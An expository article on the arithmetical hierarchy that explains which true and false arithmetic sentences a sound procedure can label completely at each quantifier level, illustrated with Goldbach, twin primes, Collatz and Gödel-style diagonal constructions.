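# Which truth values of arithmetic sentences can be labeled, by level of the arithmetical hierarchy

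## Arithmetic sentences, quantifier levels and truth labels

The arithmetical hierarchy classifies statements about the natural numbers 0, 1, 2, ... by how often they switch between "there is a number" and "for every number". Logicians have used it since the 1940s to measure how far a statement is from one a computer could simply check. It also matters for training a program to predict whether mathematical statements are true, because training requires sample statements with the right answers, and some answers are much easier to get than others. One example is enough to confirm that some number has a property, and one exception is enough to refute the claim that every number has it. But checking numbers one by one can never refute the first kind of claim or confirm the second, and it may do neither for statements that mix the two.

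### The language and the numbers

A sentence of arithmetic is built from 0, a successor symbol S for "plus one", addition, multiplication, "equals", "less than", the logical words ("not", "and", "or", "if ... then"), variables, and the two quantifiers ∃ ("there is") and ∀ ("for every"). The number 3 is written S(S(S(0))). *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) also includes exponentiation, which is a convenience, since longer formulas can express powers through addition and multiplication. The variables range over the natural numbers. "x is even" has no truth value until something fixes x, so it is a formula but not a sentence. In a sentence, every variable is governed by a quantifier.

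The standard model is the ordinary natural numbers with addition and multiplication. A sentence is true if it holds in this model and false otherwise, so every sentence is one or the other, even if nobody can find out which. Logicians also study other structures that satisfy the usual axioms for the numbers but in which some sentences have a different truth value. "True" without qualification always means true in the standard model.

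The hierarchy distinguishes bounded quantifiers from unbounded ones. "There is an x below 100 such that ..." has a bounded quantifier and abbreviates a hundred-part "or", which says that the condition holds of 0, or of 1, and so on up to 99. Similarly, "For every x below 100" abbreviates a hundred-part "and". A computer can work through the cases in either. The bound can also be an expression in variables that come earlier in the sentence, because once those have values, the bound has one too. An unbounded quantifier leaves infinitely many cases, and only unbounded quantifiers count towards a sentence's level.

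### The levels, with one sentence for each

A **Δ0** sentence has bounded quantifiers only, or none. "17 is prime" is one:

1 < 17, and for every a < 17 and every b < 17, a · b ≠ 17.

This takes at most 289 multiplications. The opposite claim, that a number n is composite, can also be checked by a finite search because, as *An Intuitionistic Glance at Primes* (2025) points out, n bounds the search for two factors above 1. Prime(x) denotes the formula above with x in place of 17. It can go inside larger sentences without raising their level.

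A **Σ1** sentence puts "there is" in front of a condition of that finitely checkable sort. A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3 does, and "there is an odd perfect number" reads:

∃n (n is odd and n is perfect).

The formula for "perfect" is complicated because it has to code a list of running totals as a single number. An exponential expression in n bounds that code, so the condition is still Δ0. A number that makes a Σ1 sentence true is called a witness for it.

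A **Π1** sentence puts "for every" in front of such a condition. MathWorld's *Goldbach Conjecture* gives the standard example, that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes:

∀n (if n is even and n ≥ 4, then there are p < n and q < n with Prime(p), Prime(q) and p + q = n).

The inner "there are" is bounded by n, so it does not count toward the sentence's level. A number that makes a Π1 sentence false is called a counterexample. Here, it would be an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes.

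With a second unbounded quantifier of the other kind the sentence moves up a level. **Σ2** sentences begin with "there is" and continue with "for every". Fermat primes are primes of the form 2^(2^k) + 1, and the known ones are 3, 5, 17, 257 and 65,537. "There are only finitely many Fermat primes" becomes:

∃b ∀k (if k > b, then 2^(2^k) + 1 is not prime).

If the list ends at 65,537, then b = 4 makes the sentence true. But 4 is not the kind of witness a Σ1 sentence allows, because checking it means verifying a claim about infinitely many numbers.

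**Π2** sentences have the quantifiers the other way round. The twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many primes p have a prime neighbour at p + 2, comes out as:

∀n ∃p (p > n and Prime(p) and Prime(p + 2)).

For n = 100, the twin primes 101 and 103 work. The sentence sets no bound on how far away the next pair can be, so both quantifiers count toward its level. The logician Martin Davis called the conjecture "evidently" Π2 in a mailing-list post, *Syntactic vs semantic classification of math statements* (1998).

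The same pattern defines every higher level. Putting "there is" in front of a Πn formula gives a Σn+1 sentence, and putting "for every" in front of a Σn formula gives a Πn+1 sentence. Consecutive quantifiers of the same kind count as one. Arbital's page *Arithmetical hierarchy* explains that a pair of numbers x and y can be encoded as the single number z = 2^x · 3^y, so "there are x and y" can become "there is a z", with bounded quantifiers to recover x and y from z. Fermat's Last Theorem is therefore only Π1, even though it quantifies over four numbers, x, y, z and the exponent w. This encoding doesn't work for "for every x there is a y", because y may depend on x.

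A sentence's level depends on how it is written. Wolfram's *Statements in Peano arithmetic* gives Goldbach's conjecture in the bare symbols of the language, with no bounds, and the quantifiers run ∀∃∃∀∀∀, which makes the sentence Π3 as written. Every quantifier after the first can be bounded, because neither prime can exceed the even number they add up to, and the factors that would show one of them composite are smaller still. With these bounds in place, the sentence is Π1. Giving a sentence the lowest level of any sentence with the same truth value would erase the hierarchy by putting every sentence in Δ0. As Cantone, Omodeo and Savino explain in *Recursive Self-Identification at the Σ1/Π1 Boundary*, every true sentence has the same truth value as 0 = 0 and every false one the same as 0 = 1. Using the written form also lets a computer determine the level directly from the sentence.

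Each level also includes the lower levels. Adding a quantifier whose variable appears nowhere else does not change a sentence's meaning, so any Σ1 sentence can also be written as a Σ2 or Π2 sentence. From here on, a sentence's level is the lowest pattern it fits as written.

### Negation exchanges the two sides

To deny that some number has a property is to assert that every number lacks it, and to deny that every number has it is to assert that some number lacks it. A "not" in front of a sentence can therefore move inwards past each quantifier in turn, and it flips each one on the way. The negation of "there is an odd perfect number" is "every number fails to be an odd perfect number", which is Π1. The negation of the twin prime conjecture is

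∃n ∀p (if p > n, then p and p + 2 are not both prime),

or in plain words, twin primes run out. That is Σ2. In general the negation of a Σn sentence is a Πn sentence and the other way round, while the negation of a Δ0 sentence is still Δ0.

Anyone who learns that a Σ1 sentence is true also learns that its negation, a Π1 sentence, is false. The claims "true existential sentences are easy to confirm" and "false universal sentences are easy to refute" therefore state the same fact. Whether a sentence is easy or hard to label depends on its truth value as well as on whether it is Σ or Π.

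### Labels, labelers and predictors

A label is the word "true" or "false" attached to a sentence for training or testing. Labels are final unless described here as provisional, which means that the procedure behind them may later change them. A labeler is a computer procedure that outputs labeled sentences one after another and never withdraws one. It is sound if every label it outputs agrees with the standard model.

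Soundness requires only that every label a labeler outputs be correct, so a labeler that outputs nothing is sound, though useless. A labeler also doesn't have to indicate which sentences it will never label. Someone who has waited a year for a label on Goldbach's conjecture therefore cannot tell whether one will ever come.

A set is computably enumerable if some program lists its members; the program need not identify the nonmembers. The sentences that a labeler marks "true" form such a set, and so do the ones it marks "false". Cantone and colleagues study nearly the same object, a predicate that accepts sentences as known. The predicate is "recursively enumerable", an older term for computably enumerable, which means that some program can list the sentences it accepts. It is also "factive", which means that all of those sentences are true. It has no separate way to mark a sentence false,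 but accepting the sentence's negation has the same effect.

A truth predictor, by contrast, is a learned function that gives every sentence a probability of being true, including sentences for which no label will ever exist. Suppose a predictor gave probability 1 to every true sentence and 0 to every false one, and some formula of arithmetic defined it. Then "the predictor gives this sentence the value 1" would be a formula that picks out exactly the true sentences, and Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that no formula of arithmetic does that. Mercier and colleagues set out this argument for probabilities on sentences, a result they trace to Gaifman and Snir in 1982. Every function that a computer can calculate has a defining formula in arithmetic, so no program can be a perfect predictor, however much data it is trained on, though many imperfect ones remain possible.

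### True, provable, labeled

An arithmetic sentence can be true without having a proof, and it can have a proof without our knowing whether it is true.

A formal theory consists of axioms and rules of inference, with a mechanical test for whether something is an axiom and whether a step follows the rules. A proof is a finite text that a computer can check. The usual theory for the natural numbers is Peano arithmetic (PA), which has a short list of axioms about 0, successor, addition and multiplication, plus induction. Induction is the principle that if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. A program can go through all possible texts, check which are proofs in PA, and list the sentences they prove, so the set of sentences provable in PA is computably enumerable.

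The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* explains that the set of all true sentences of arithmetic contains, for each sentence, either the sentence or its negation, but that no mechanically recognizable list of axioms generates this set. This is one form of Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. If a theory of arithmetic proves only true sentences and its axioms are mechanically recognizable, then some sentences are independent of it, meaning that the theory neither proves nor refutes them, although each still has a truth value.

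Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty*, give an example from a much stronger theory, ZFC, the set theory in which nearly all of mathematics can be carried out. "ZFC is consistent" means that no ZFC proof ends in a contradiction, and since proofs can be coded as numbers, this is a Π1 sentence of arithmetic. ZFC does not decide it, but the consensus is that it is true, so people are willing to label a sentence "true" even when their main theory does not prove it. Dean and Naibo raise the case in response to a worry about confusing falsity with the absence of a proof. This confusion would be a serious mistake for anyone building a data set, who might mark a sentence "false" because a theory does not prove it.

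A provable sentence can lack a label simply because nobody has found a proof. Fermat's Last Theorem was already true and provable from the standard axioms in 1950, but it had no label until Andrew Wiles completed his proof in 1994. Goldbach's conjecture, which MathWorld lists as open, also has no label, and nobody knows which truth value it has or whether the standard axioms settle it.

### The question as a table

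Whether a procedure can output the label "true", or the label "false", for sentences at a given level is too easy a question if asked about one sentence at a time. Suppose one program prints "Goldbach's conjecture: true" and stops, and another prints "Goldbach's conjecture: false" and stops. One of them is a sound labeler, but neither is useful because nobody knows which one it is. The same construction works for every sentence at every level. Cantone and colleagues similarly distinguish whether each truth might yield to some convincing argument from whether a single mechanical procedure can capture all the truths of a class. Mathematics can give a definite answer to the second question.

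The table therefore shows, for each level and label, whether one sound labeler eventually gives that label to every sentence in the level for which it is correct. The Δ0 row is complete, since a finite computation decides each of those sentences. In the other rows, a letter stands for an answer still to be found. Each letter appears twice because negation exchanges Σ and Π.

| Level | Unbounded quantifiers | Example | "True" for every true sentence? | "False" for every false sentence? |
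| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Δ0 | none | 17 is prime | yes | yes |
| Σ1 | ∃ | There is an odd perfect number | A | B |
| Π1 | ∀ | Goldbach's conjecture | B | A |
| Σ2 | ∃∀ | There are only finitely many Fermat primes | C | D |
| Π2 | ∀∃ | The twin prime conjecture | D | C |

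## Labels found by searching through numbers

The simplest labeler tries numbers one after another. Arbital gives the Σ1 sentence "there is a y such that y^9 = 9^y". To label it, a program computes both sides for y = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and outputs "true" at the first y where they are equal. At 2 the sides are 512 and 81, so the program continues. At 9 both sides are 9^9, so it labels the sentence "true" on the tenth test.

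For a Π1 sentence, a program tests 0, 1, 2 and so on, and outputs "false" at the first counterexample. For example, it labels "Every x satisfies x · x ≠ x + 6" false when it reaches 3, because 3 · 3 and 3 + 6 both equal 9.

Replacing the variable with a number leaves a Δ0 sentence, so each test ends with a correct answer and the labels are sound. If a witness w exists, the loop finds it after at most w + 1 tests; otherwise, it runs forever and outputs nothing. Whether the loop stops has little to do with how hard the sentence is. Arbital's example "for all numbers x, 1 + x = x + 1" is obviously true, but the loop never labels it because there is always another x to test.

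### One program for all the sentences

A labeler for the whole class interleaves its searches. If it took the sentences in turn, it would search forever on the first false Σ1 sentence and never reach the later ones.

Every sentence is a finite string of symbols, so a program can go through all strings, short ones first, and keep those that have the form of a Σ1 or a Π1 sentence. Call them S0, S1, S2 and so on. At stage n the program tests S0 at the number n, S1 at n − 1, and so on down to Sn at 0. It skips any sentence that already has a label. Suppose, for illustration, that the list begins like this:

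- S0: some x has x · x = 9.
- S1: every x has x · x ≠ x + 6.
- S2: some x has x · x = 7.
- S3: Goldbach's conjecture.
- S4: there is an odd perfect number.

| Stage | Tests | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | S0 at 0 | none |
| 1 | S0 at 1, S1 at 0 | none |
| 2 | S0 at 2, S1 at 1, S2 at 0 | none |
| 3 | S0 at 3, S1 at 2, S2 at 1, S3 at 0 | S0 is true |
| 4 | S1 at 3, S2 at 2, S3 at 1, S4 at 0 | S1 is false |

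Stage n has at most n + 1 tests, and each test ends, so the program always reaches the next stage. If w is the first witness or counterexample for Si, the program labels Si at stage i + w. So this one program eventually labels every true Σ1 sentence and every false Π1 sentence.

The program never labels S2. A person can easily see that no number works, because 3 · 3 is already more than 7 and larger numbers have larger squares, but the program has no rule for drawing that conclusion. It goes on testing S2 at 4, 5, 6 and beyond, as it would for a sentence whose first witness is 10^30. A time limit would end the search, but printing "false" at that point would be a guess.

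### Halting programs

"This program halts" is the typical Σ1 sentence. A run that halts is a finite list of memory states, where each state follows from the one before by the program's instructions and the program stops at the last one. A single number can code the whole list, and checking a coded list takes a bounded amount of work. So "program P halts" means "some number codes a complete run of P", which is Σ1.

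Conversely, any Σ1 sentence translates into a program that tests 0, 1, 2, ... and stops at the first witness, so the program halts exactly when the sentence is true. Labeling every true Σ1 sentence therefore amounts to listing every program that halts.

For Goldbach's conjecture, the program looks for a counterexample and stops if it finds one. The conjecture is true if and only if the program runs forever. Watching it run cannot establish this, because it might still stop later. No procedure can determine for every program whether it runs forever, a theorem that goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936.

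### Two conjectures with counterexamples

Leonhard Euler conjectured in the eighteenth century that, for every n above 2, it takes at least n positive nth powers to add up to an nth power. Two cubes would then never sum to a cube, and four fifth powers would never sum to a fifth power. Like Fermat's Last Theorem, the conjecture is Π1, so a single failure refutes it. Lander and Parkin (1966), in *Counterexample to Euler's conjecture on sums of like powers*, published one, which they had found by direct search on a CDC 6600 computer:

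27^5 + 84^5 + 110^5 + 133^5 = 144^5.

Both sides come to 61,917,364,224. Their note is a few lines long, which is enough because any reader can redo the sum. The example is the smallest case of four fifth powers adding up to a fifth power. There are only about 18 million ways to choose four numbers below 144, so the search was small for a computer, yet the conjecture had stood for nearly two centuries.

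George Pólya's conjecture of 1919 took far more searching. He conjectured that, for every n from 2 upwards, at least half of the numbers from 1 to n have an odd number of prime factors, counted with repeats (8 = 2 · 2 · 2 has three, and 1 has none). For n = 10, exactly half do, namely 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8. A finite count settles each n, so the conjecture is Π1. It first fails at n = 906,150,257, where 453,075,129 numbers have an even count and 453,075,128 have an odd one.

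The conjecture could be labeled "false" before anyone knew that number. C. B. Haselgrove proved in 1958 that a counterexample exists, without giving one. R. Sherman Lehman found an explicit counterexample in 1960, and Minoru Tanaka identified the smallest one in 1980. Given enough time, the interleaved program would have produced the same label without using Haselgrove's mathematics.

A search doesn't have to try candidates in order. Dean and Naibo examine three open questions that people settled with automated help. One of the results improves a lower bound for cap sets, which are collections of points in a certain kind of grid with no three in a line. That search combined a large language model with other techniques. Dean and Naibo class all three methods as refinements of generate-and-test, and all three results as Σ1 statements. The label's soundness depends only on the test, so the candidates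 can come from a language model, a lucky guess or a plain count. Counting through the numbers in order also makes the search complete, because it eventually reaches every number.

### Two searches without a label

*Empirical verification of the even Goldbach conjecture and computation of prime gaps* (Oliveira e Silva, Herzog and Pardi, 2014) reports the largest published test of Goldbach's conjecture, which covered every even number up to 4 × 10^18 and found no counterexample. For each even number, the program looked for the two primes that add up to it with the smaller prime as small as possible, and that prime never exceeded 9,781. According to the project's web page, *Goldbach conjecture verification*, the main run ended in April 2012 and the project took about 782 years of single-core processor time in total. *A Lock-Free, GPU-Resident Architecture for the Verification of Goldbach's Conjecture*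 (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) still gives 4 × 10^18 as the peer-reviewed record.

These searches have labeled the Δ0 sentence "Every even number from 4 to 4 × 10^18 is the sum of two primes" as true. Goldbach's conjecture itself remains unlabeled because infinitely many even numbers lie beyond that limit. In Science News' *Prime conjecture verified to new heights*, the number theorist Herman te Riele said of an earlier record that such computations prove the conjecture for a finite set of even numbers and might hint at a proof or disproof for the rest.

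"There is an odd perfect number" is Σ1, so a search could only label it "true", and nobody has found a witness. *Odd perfect numbers are greater than 10^1500* (Ochem and Rao, 2012) proves the bound in its title, and MathWorld's *Odd Perfect Number* lists an extension of the computation to 10^2200.

No computer could test that many numbers one at a time, so the method rules out whole families of them by following their prime factors. If N is perfect, its divisors, including N, add up to 2N. Suppose N is odd and divisible by 9 but not by 27. The divisors of 9 add up to 1 + 3 + 9 = 13, so 13 divides 2N and therefore N. The program then tries each possible power of 13 in N, which forces further primes, and continues until each branch ends in a contradiction or in a number above the bound. This works much better than checking each number, but it again proves only a Δ0 sentence, that no odd perfect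 number lies below 10^2200. Raising the bound will never justify labeling the Σ1 sentence "false".

Searches have found no counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and no odd perfect number, which suggests that the conjecture is true and that no odd perfect numbers exist. If so, searching will never label either sentence.

Searches that find nothing are also harder to check than successful ones. Anyone can verify Lander and Parkin's five numbers in a minute, but "no counterexample up to 4 × 10^18" comes with no short certificate. The Goldbach project ran a second check on everything up to 4 × 10^17, a tenth of the range. Llorente-Saguer ran a search on graphics processors up to 10^13, and had to correct two defects in the first version of the program, repeat measurements and withdraw some results. Llorente-Saguer's archive holds no certificates for individual numbers either, so checking the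 claim means running the computation again.

Shortcuts can also make a labeler unsound. Llorente-Saguer's program tries only primes up to 10^8 as the smaller member of a pair. If it found no pair for some even number, that number would still need an exhaustive check before it counted as a counterexample. A labeler that skipped this check could label a true sentence "false".

### Two quantifiers: twin primes

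The twin prime conjecture is that for every n, there is a pair of twin primes above n. For any fixed n, the claim that such a pair exists is a Σ1 sentence, so a search can confirm it. For example, the pair 101 and 103 confirms the claim for every n up to 100. If the conjecture is true, a search can label each of its instances "true" in finite time.

But there are infinitely many instances, and each pair settles only finitely many, so neither 101 and 103 nor any larger pair can prove the conjecture. In 2016 the volunteer computing project PrimeGrid found a pair of primes with 388,342 digits each, which confirms every instance below it, more than 10^388,341 of them.

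With Goldbach's conjecture the search could at least hope for the label "false", because a counterexample to it is something a computer can check. Twin primes do not offer even that. Suppose they run out and the last pair lies below 10^50. Then n = 10^50 is a failing instance, and to say so is to say

∀p (if p > 10^50, then p and p + 2 are not both prime).

This is a Π1 sentence, and under the supposition it is true, so search can never confirm it. Even with the right n, the program would keep searching for a pair above 10^50, never find one, and never output "false".

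The negation, "there are only finitely many twin primes", is Σ2 and has the same problem with its witnesses. A program can pick a bound b and search for a twin pair above it, replacing b with a larger number whenever it finds one. If there are infinitely many twin primes, it replaces bounds forever, and if there are finitely many, it eventually reaches a correct bound and searches forever for a pair that doesn't exist. In both cases, at every moment the program has a current bound and has not yet found a pair above it, so it can never soundly output a label.

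### Two quantifiers: Collatz

The Collatz conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 7, the sequence climbs to 52 and reaches 1 in 16 steps, while from 27 it climbs to 9,232 and takes 111 steps. The conjecture can be written as "for every starting number n, there is a number of steps k after which the sequence is at 1". This puts no bound on k, so the sentence as written is Π2.

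Confirming an instance is easy in principle, since the program only has to run the path until it hits 1. People who check long ranges go through the starting numbers in order and stop each path as soon as it drops below its start, because a smaller number has already passed. Even numbers drop at once. A number of the form 4k + 1 above 1 goes to 12k + 4, then 6k + 2, then 3k + 1, which is smaller than the start. That leaves the numbers of the form 4k + 3 (Elsenhans 2025, *Numerical verification of the Collatz conjecture for billion digit random numbers*). Angeltveit (2026), in *An improved algorithm for checking the Collatz conjecture for all n<2^N*, estimates that with further shortcuts a program would have to run fewer than 0.02% of the numbers up to 2^72 explicitly.

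*Improved verification limit for the convergence of the Collatz conjecture* (Barina, 2025) reports that every starting number below 2^71 reaches 1. The project's page, Barina's *Convergence verification of the Collatz problem*, now gives a limit of 2,075 × 2^60, a little over 1% higher. Elsenhans has an algorithm that can check random starting numbers of up to ten billion digits on an ordinary PC, but it does not cover every number up to that size. These results confirm the conjecture for particular starting numbers without proving it for all of them.

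A starting number could be a counterexample to the Collatz conjecture in two ways, and search handles them differently. One is that its path enters a loop that doesn't contain 1. A program would detect the repeated number, and anyone could check the loop because it is finite, so search would label the conjecture "false" even though the sentence is Π2. The loop would be very long. Angeltveit calculates that verifying all starts below 2^75 would allow known techniques to show that any such loop has a length of at least 2,302,268,119,908.

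The other possibility is a path that grows without end and never repeats. We could not tell any finite stretch of it from the start of a path that comes down much later. The claim that the path from this particular n never reaches 1 is Π1, and a search could not confirm it, just as a search could not confirm that a pair of twin primes is the last.

### Three quantifiers and more

At level two, search can at least confirm single instances of a true Π2 sentence. At level three even that goes. Take the sentence "some gap d above 0 separates infinitely many pairs of primes":

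∃d ∀n ∃p (d > 0, p > n, and p and p + d are both prime).

This sentence is Σ3. To confirm the proposed witness d = 2, a program would have to confirm the twin prime conjecture. In general, substituting a proposed witness into a Σn+1 sentence leaves a Πn sentence, and for n ≥ 1 search has no general way to confirm a true Πn sentence. Refuting a Πn+1 sentence by a counterexample runs into the same problem, because the program must confirm the negation of a Σn instance, which is also a Πn sentence. Labeling a Π sentence "true" or a Σ sentence "false" would require the program to check infinitely many numbers. So from level two on, search cannot in general establish either label for Σ or Π sentences.

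Yet the Σ3 sentence about gaps does have a label, because Yitang Zhang proved in 2013 that some gap below 70 million separates infinitely many pairs of primes. His proof does not determine which gap it is, and it did not involve searching for the right d. As with a hypothetical Collatz loop, a particular sentence can be labeled even if the table has a "no" for its level.

### Evidence and labels

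Partial confirmation may change a sentence's probability, but it is not a label. Arbital says of Π2 sentences that we can become a little more confident each time we find the required p for a new n, and a little less confident when a long search for the p required by one n finds nothing. How much the probability should change depends on more than the number of cases.

There is a good reason to become much more confident in Goldbach's conjecture. Hardy and Littlewood conjectured a formula for the number of ways to write an even number as a sum of two primes, and the Goldbach project reports that a refined version is off by at most 401,900 for any even number up to 2^40. Near 2^40 the formula predicts roughly two billion ways or more, and the predicted number keeps growing. A counterexample beyond that point would have zero ways, so the formula would have to be off by about two billion or more.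 Pólya's conjecture also held in hundreds of millions of cases, but the two tallies it compares stay close together relative to n, so a small drift was enough to put the wrong one ahead.

However strong such evidence is, no fixed number of agreeing cases can serve as a rule for final labels. Suppose a program outputs "true" once a Π1 sentence has passed its first N tests, at 0 through N − 1. Whatever N is, the program will wrongly output "true" for "every number is smaller than N", which passes those tests but fails at N.

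For search alone, the letter A in the table of levels becomes "yes", and B, C and D become "no":

| Level | "True" for every true sentence? | "False" for every false sentence? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Δ0 | yes, by a finite computation | yes, by a finite computation |
| Σ1 | yes, at the first witness | no, there are always more numbers to try |
| Π1 | no, there are always more numbers to try | yes, at the first counterexample |
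| Σ2 | no, a correct witness leaves a true Π1 sentence to confirm | no, there are always more candidates to refute |
| Π2 | no, there are always more instances to confirm | no, a failing instance leaves a true Π1 sentence to confirm |
| Σn and Πn, n ≥ 3 | no | no |

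## Which truth values a procedure can label completely

Using a better method than counting through the numbers would not change the table. If search cannot label every true sentence of a level "true", no other sound labeler can, and the same holds for false sentences and the label "false". A labeler that used induction, algebra, or methods nobody has invented yet could still label many sentences that search never reaches, such as "for all numbers x, 1 + x = x + 1".

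### A test for any class of sentences

Cantone and colleagues give a general test for any class of sentences that a program can recognize by their form, such as the Σ2 sentences. A sound labeler that marks every true sentence in the class "true" exists if and only if the set of these true sentences is computably enumerable.

If such a labeler exists, a program can run it and print only the sentences of the class that it labels "true". Everything printed is true because the labeler is sound, and every true sentence of the class is printed because the labeler covers them all. Conversely, if a program lists exactly the true sentences of the class, attaching the label "true" to each one turns it into a sound labeler with complete coverage.

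Σ1 is the only standard level above Δ0 whose true sentences a procedure can list completely. The interleaved search lists them, and the proofs below rule out Πn for every n ≥ 1 and Σn for every n ≥ 2. Cantone and colleagues describe their theorem's role as organizational and do not claim to strengthen the classical results behind it. They add generality, since the theorem covers any program that accepts only true sentences.

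The test also works for classes that cut across the levels, such as the sentences without multiplication. These can have any number of quantifiers. For instance, "for every x there is a y such that x = y + y or x = y + y + 1" is Π2. Presburger arithmetic consists of the axioms of PA without the two for multiplication, restricted to this smaller language. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* mentions that it proves or refutes every sentence in the language. A program can search for a proof of a sentence and a proof of its negation side by side, and one of the two searches always succeeds. The program can therefore label every true and every false sentence in this class, whatever the sentence's level.

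### A true Π1 sentence that the labeler misses

Let L be any sound labeler. We construct a Π1 sentence G that is true exactly when L never marks G "true".

It may seem suspicious that a sentence about numbers can refer to itself. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* first shows the trick in English. Apply a predicate to its own quotation, as in "'is English' is English", and call the result the predicate's diagonalization. Now take the predicate "has a diagonalization that L never marks true". Its diagonalization is:

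"has a diagonalization that L never marks true" has a diagonalization that L never marks true.

This is a claim about the diagonalization of the quoted predicate, and it is itself that diagonalization. In arithmetic, code numbers do the work of the quotation marks:

1. Number all formulas, in such a way that a program can get from a formula to its number and back.
2. If formula number k has one free variable, replace that variable with the numeral for k, and call the resulting sentence D(k). A program can compute D(k) from k.
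3. A program can confirm "L marks D(x) 'true' at some point" by running L and waiting. The numbers x for which this holds therefore form a computably enumerable set, and every such set has a Σ1 formula that picks out its members. Here the formula is "there is an s such that A(x, s)", where A is Δ0. One can think of s as coding a record of L's run up to the moment when the label appears.
4. Let F(x) be the formula "for every s, not A(x, s)", and let f be its number. G is the sentence D(f), which is "for every s, not A(f, s)".

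G has one unbounded quantifier, "for every", so it is Π1. Since D(f) is G, G is true exactly when L never marks G "true".

G is true exactly when L never marks it "true". If L did mark G "true", then G would be true because L is sound, so L would never mark it "true", which is a contradiction. Therefore L never marks G "true", and G is a true Π1 sentence. L doesn't mark G "false" either, because that label would be wrong.

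Each level includes the lower ones, so G is also a true Πn sentence for every higher n, and L fails at those levels too.

The construction needs only the text of L's program, so it produces a sentence G for any labeler, including one whose soundness is in doubt. If the labeler marks G "true", then G is false and the label is wrong. If it does not, then G is true and the labeler has missed it. When L lists the theorems of a formal theory, this result becomes Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, and Cantone and colleagues prove that the two results are equivalent.

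### Σ2 and above

For Σn with n ≥ 2, Cantone and colleagues use the hierarchy theorem, by which formulas at each level define some sets of numbers that no lower-level formula defines. The Σ1 formulas define exactly the computably enumerable sets, so for n ≥ 2 some Σn formula defines a set that is not computably enumerable.

One such set is R, the set of programs that run forever when given their own number as input, under a fixed numbering of all programs. "Program x runs forever on input x" is a Π1 formula, since it is the negation of a halting claim. Adding an unused quantifier "there is a z" in front makes it Σ2, and adding more unused quantifiers makes it Σn for any higher n.

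To see that R is not computably enumerable, suppose that some program lists it. Then there is a program H that, on input x, runs the listing program and halts if x appears. So H halts on x exactly when program x runs forever on x. When the input is H's own number, H halts exactly when it runs forever, which is impossible. This is a small variation on the proof of Turing's theorem sketched in *Undecidable problems* (Poonen, 2012).

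Suppose that, for some n ≥ 2, a sound labeler marks every true Σn sentence "true". Let φ(x) be the Σn formula for R. For each number k, the Σn sentence φ(k) is true exactly when k belongs to R. A program could then list R by running the labeler and printing k whenever it marks φ(k) "true". Since no program lists R, no such labeler exists.

Cantone and colleagues point out that the standard construction produces G in Π1 form, while the Σ2 class contains only sentences of the form "there is ... for every ...". Adding an unused quantifier in step 4 fixes this. If F(x) is "there is a z such that for every s, not A(x, s)", the resulting sentence is Σ2 as written, and L misses it for the same reason as before. Adding the quantifier to G afterward might not work, because L need not treat equivalent sentences alike and might mark "there is a z such that G" true while leaving G unlabeled.

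### The "false" column

No sound labeler marks every false Σ1 sentence "false". If one did, a second program could take each sentence marked "false", negate it, move the "not" inwards, and mark the result "true". Every true Π1 sentence is the negation of a false Σ1 sentence, so the second program would mark every true Π1 sentence "true", which we have just seen no sound labeler does.

Every "no" at the higher levels also holds for the opposite side by the same translation, so the table's answers for search hold for every sound labeler.

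### One sentence at a time

Every sound labeler misses some true Π1 sentence, but no sentence is missed by all of them. For example, two one-line programs can label Goldbach's conjecture, one by printing "true" and the other by printing "false", and one of them is correct. Poonen notes that the same holds for any single yes-or-no question.

This extends to any finite collection. One of the 2^1000 ways to assign "true" and "false" to a thousand sentences is correct for every sentence, so a program that prints that assignment is a sound labeler with complete coverage. Cantone and colleagues give the extreme case, a class whose only member is "PA is consistent". Its set of truths has at most one member, so that set is computably enumerable and the class passes the test, although PA (if it is consistent) does not prove the sentence.

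Being Π2 therefore does not make the twin prime conjecture hopeless. The theorem has no bearing on any individual conjecture, but it also does not help find the right program.

### Some sentences at every level

The theorem rules out complete coverage only. At every level there are sentences that a labeler can handle easily, such as:

For every a there is a b such that for every c there is a d with a = b and c = d.

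This is Π4, and it is true because b can equal a and d can equal c. It would stay true if the variables ranged over anything else, because it depends only on the meaning of "every", "there is", "and" and "equals". Logicians call such sentences valid. Gödel proved in 1930 that the valid sentences are exactly the ones that the rules of logic prove without special axioms. A program can therefore list all the valid sentences, however many quantifiers they have, and mark them "true" and their negations "false". The negation of the example is a false Σ4 sentence, and adding quantifiers gives further examples at any level.

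Such labels can come from validity and also from the sentences without multiplication. A labeler can combine these two sources, add every theorem of PA, and remain sound. The proofs do not rule out that such a labeler covers most of the sentences people care about.

### Adding the missed sentence

We can extend L to label G. Let L1 be the program that prints "G: true" and then behaves like L. If L is sound, then G is true, so L1 is sound too, and anyone who trusts L has equally good reason to trust L1.

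But L1 is a different program, so the construction gives a different sentence, G1, which is true exactly when L1 never marks G1 "true", and L1 misses it. Adding G1 gives L2, which misses G2, and so on. No finite number of additions can complete the labels. If L missed only finitely many true Π1 sentences, a program could print those first and then run L, and it would label them all, which the construction rules out for any sound program. So every sound labeler misses infinitely many true Π1 sentences.

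A single program can make all the additions, because it can compute each new sentence from the text of the program before it. Let Lω be a program that runs L and, in between, prints G, G1, G2 and the rest of the series, each with the label "true". Lω is sound and covers more than any of the numbered labelers. But because Lω is a single program, it also misses a sentence, and the process can be repeated starting from Lω.

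Turing studied this kind of extension for formal theories in 1939. *Feferman's completeness theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024) describes a series of theories that starts from PA and at each step adds the principle that whatever the previous theory proves is true. After all the finite steps, the series continues from everything so far combined. Turing showed that for any true Π1 sentence, some version of this series proves it one step beyond the finite ones. Solomon Feferman proved in 1962 that, with a stronger form of the principle and a longer series, every true sentence of arithmetic, at any level, can be proved this way.

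This falls short of complete coverage because the result holds only for "some version" of the series. Many different programs can describe the same order of steps, and what the series proves depends on the program used. According to Pakhomov and colleagues, Turing's and Feferman's proofs rely on descriptions built for the purpose, and recognizing such a description as the intended one requires already knowing that the target sentence is true. The same problem arose with the two programs for Goldbach's conjecture. Some single routes through the steps even prove every true sentence of arithmetic, but *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) explains that identifying such a route is harder than identifying the truths themselves.

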